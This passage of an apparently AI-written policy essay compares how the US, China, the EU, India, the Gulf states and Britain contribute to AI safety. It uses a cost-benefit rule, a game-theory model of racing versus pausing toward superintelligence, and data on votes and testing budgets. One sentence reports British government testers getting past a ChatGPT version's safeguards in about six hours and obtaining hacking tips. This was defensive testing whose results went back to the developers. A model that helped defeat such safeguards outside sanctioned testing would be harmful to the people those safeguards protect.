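where Δp is how much the contribution lowers the probability of a disaster, L is the state's own loss if the disaster happens, c is the direct cost, and v is the value of any lead over rivals that the state gives up. Suppose a contribution lowers the probability by 0.5 percentage points, the loss would be 1,000 units and the direct cost is 2. The benefit is 5 units, so a state with no lead to lose contributes. A state that would also give up a lead worth 6 faces a total cost of 8 and refuses. Both have the same estimate of the risk.

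A government can contribute to safety in many ways without slowing its companies, such as paying testers or sending a scientist to an international panel, but pausing development could make it lose the race. A state's position in AI should therefore affect how much it restrains development much more than how much it spends on tests.

### Leaving the work to others

A small state may think a disaster very likely and still do nothing. Suppose a disaster would cost each of ten states 1,000 units, and a testing institute that costs 20 units would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The institute would save each state an expected 5 units, so no state will build it alone, even though it would save the ten states 50 units in total. If they split the cost, each pays 2 and gains 5.

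Now suppose a larger country, with more to lose, builds the institute by itself. A second institute would find mostly the same problems and might lower the risk by only another 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 1 unit to a small state. If even a modest institute costs 5 units, the small state stays out, which economists call free-riding. It would do the same if it thought the disaster three times as likely and expected a second institute to lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points, because that would save it only 3 units.

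Free-riding is less tempting when contributors get something that others don't. Britain's testers were the only ones outside the United States with early access to Mythos, and what they learn can help protect British networks. A small state that leaves all the testing to Britain has to rely on whatever Britain publishes.

### A model of the race to superintelligence

Restraint is the contribution that requires the greatest sacrifice from a country near the front of the AI race. Critics of a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant work) argue that each power will keep racing whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used game theory to work out when this is true in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.

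In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that gets superintelligence first and safely receives 1 unit, and the other receives 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if the winner loses control, which has a 15% chance of happening if the winner raced and no chance if it paused. Racing also makes a state faster. When two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a state that races against a paused rival wins about 82% of the time (with the uncertainty σ, explained below, set at 0.1).

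A state does best to pause if C reaches a threshold, which depends on what its rival does:

If the rival pauses: C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If the rival races: C ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster (0.85), and q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. B, the speed gained by racing, equals (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the race's outcome. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. So a state will match its rival's pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but it will pause alone only if losing control is nearly nine times as bad.

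Roussel and colleagues named four "worlds" that follow from these thresholds. The figures in the table come from their formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| World | Cost of losing control (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6, for equal states | Both race |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9, for equal states | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9, for equal states | Both pause |
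| Subversion | 1.4 to 3.6, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice | The leader pauses and the other races |

Suppose C is 3 and the states are equal. Each expects 0.5 units if both pause and about 0.33 if it races while the other pauses, so neither wants to break the pause. But if its rival is racing, a state expects −0.19 from pausing and −0.03 from racing, so it races too. The critics are right about Preemption, where each state races even though both might do better by pausing. In Trust, the obstacle is that neither state can be sure what the other will do, and inspections or a record of kept promises could help.

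The result depends heavily on how Roussel and colleagues model a pause. One of the two states always gets superintelligence, even when both pause, so a pause removes the danger without giving up the technology. A ban that delayed the benefits by decades would be much less attractive. They describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it affects only who wins. When σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives less of an advantage.

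The 15% risk matters just as much. It is based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but those surveys didn't cover a race between two governments. Suppose an official thinks racing carries only a 5% risk but gives the same gain in speed. The threshold for matching a rival's pause then rises from 1.6 to about 6.8. With C at 3, this official would break a pause that a colleague who accepted the 15% figure would keep. A government's risk estimate could therefore decide whether it keeps a pause, but the model can't be used to test this for governments that disagree, because both face the same risk and the same C. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work.

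They also assume the states choose only once. Real governments could pause for six months, watch each other and start again, which might make a pause easier to keep. Having more than two competitors would probably make it harder.

The model also implies that a bigger lead doesn't always give a state more to lose by slowing down, as a simple reading of the contribution rule would suggest. A state that is far ahead can pause and probably still win, while one that is barely ahead could lose the race. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. By that measure, the United States can slow down with little risk. But the AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open models had cyber skills similar to those of closed frontier models released four to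 seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If model skill decides the race, slowing down is becoming riskier for the United States.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and that this would make a stable pause easier to reach. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though anyone can check their formulas. Their evidence about governments is weaker than their mathematics, and it includes Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

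### Endorsements, votes and signatures

The easiest contribution is political backing, which the United States withheld twice in 2026. It gave feedback on drafts of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the final version, although the 2025 edition had named the Commerce Department. The EU, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE nominated experts to advise on the report. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also wrote a foreword to the review by Bengio and colleagues, calling the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature".

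That same month the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. China, India and the two Gulf states must each have voted in favour or not voted.

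Neither refusal is much evidence of how likely Washington thinks a disaster is. The United States objected at the UN on grounds of sovereignty and the UN's role, weeks after leaving the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. The other governments' support is no better evidence that they are worried. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Tanner and colleagues reported that, in written submissions before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

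Summit signatures are even less informative about what a state contributes. All the governments compared here signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. China, India and the EU signed in Paris in 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. The United States then signed in New Delhi in 2026. According to Common Dreams, Vaishnaw said the organisers were trying to "maximize the number" of countries and hoped for more than 80. A text acceptable to 80 governments can't commit any of them to much. A ranking by signatures would put India ahead of Britain, even though Britain pays for far more of the testing.

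### Money, staff and tests

Britain is a useful yardstick because AISI does what many governments say someone should do. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million a year after that until 2030. In October 2026, after the testing incidents, the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI has roughly 100 employees. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how they got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, and how they share such results with the companies to help them fix the problems.

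ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The centre has no permanent head and has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's, because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan to the American centre's annual funding. It also reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The tests continued, but other governments could no longer use the findings.

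The United States could spend more on safety without losing its lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an adequate centre would need $67–155 million a year. If the centre cost $100 million a year and an AI disaster would cost the country $100 billion, it would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. An official who put that chance at only 1% could justify the spending by believing that testing would prevent one in ten such disasters.

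Michael Kratsios, who had dismissed "speculative risks" in New Delhi, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, though the bill's sponsor thinks it needs close to $100 million. The bill doesn't offer more partly because a House committee set a ceiling, Transformer reported.

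Budgets for the Chinese, Indian and Gulf testing bodies are harder to compare. Tanner and colleagues noted that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests Chinese models, invited organisations worldwide in July to pool their AI evaluation methods. The EU's evaluation unit is smaller than AISI, but it can demand information that AISI has to request.

### Where concern and contribution part

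| Government | Stated concern about loss of control | State testing | Binding duties on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Low at the White House | $10 million a year, with assessments unpublished since June | No federal duties |
| China | High in technical texts | A state-affiliated academy tests Chinese models | Registration and security assessment, mainly of content |
| EU | High | 36 people in the evaluation unit | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
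| India | Low | An AI Safety Institute | Mostly voluntary guidelines |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Little recent comment | No comparable figures | None known |
| Britain, for comparison | High | About 100 people and at least £60 million a year | AISI has no regulatory powers |

The EU and Britain offer some evidence that worried governments contribute more. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reported that the EU's technology commissioner has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. In November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said he would seek a G20 agreement on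 AI safety, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

But neither has much of a lead to lose, so the contribution rule would predict the same behaviour even if neither were unusually worried. The EU's duties on frontier models fall mostly on foreign companies. Even so, the Commission has only a very small evaluation unit, although its president has warned of extinction.

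China expresses great concern about AI risk but shows little restraint. The rule predicts this for a country that hopes to catch up, even if its leaders fully believe their advisers' warnings.

Indian officials play down distant disasters, but India nominated an expert to the scientific review and its minister endorsed the result. India gave up almost nothing to do either. The United States also contributes more than Trump's language suggests. His officials kept the testing centre and signed new agreements with three companies in May.

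The American budget is the best test of the link, because the official reading changed while the country's position did not. FedScoop reported that the centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, a period that began under Biden and ended under Trump. Under Trump, Washington's backing for international science changed, and later so did the publication of test results. The administration evidently had more influence over these than over the money, which Congress controls.

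None of the five states has accepted a limit on how fast its own companies may develop AI. The American order in June kept Mythos from foreigners but did not stop anyone from building a stronger model. Slowing development could mean losing a lead to rivals, so the absence of limits is weak evidence that governments think the danger is small.

### Safety work inside American companies

American companies do most of the leading safety research, regardless of what the US government signs. They build the most capable models and can study them before anyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the scientific report that their government declined to back. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice what the British government is putting into the lab.

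Companies do this work rather than the American state, and they have commercial reasons to do it and to choose what they publish. Outside testers still find problems that the companies miss. Transformer reported that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The companies voluntarily let AISI test these models, and Britain has no legal power to make them continue.
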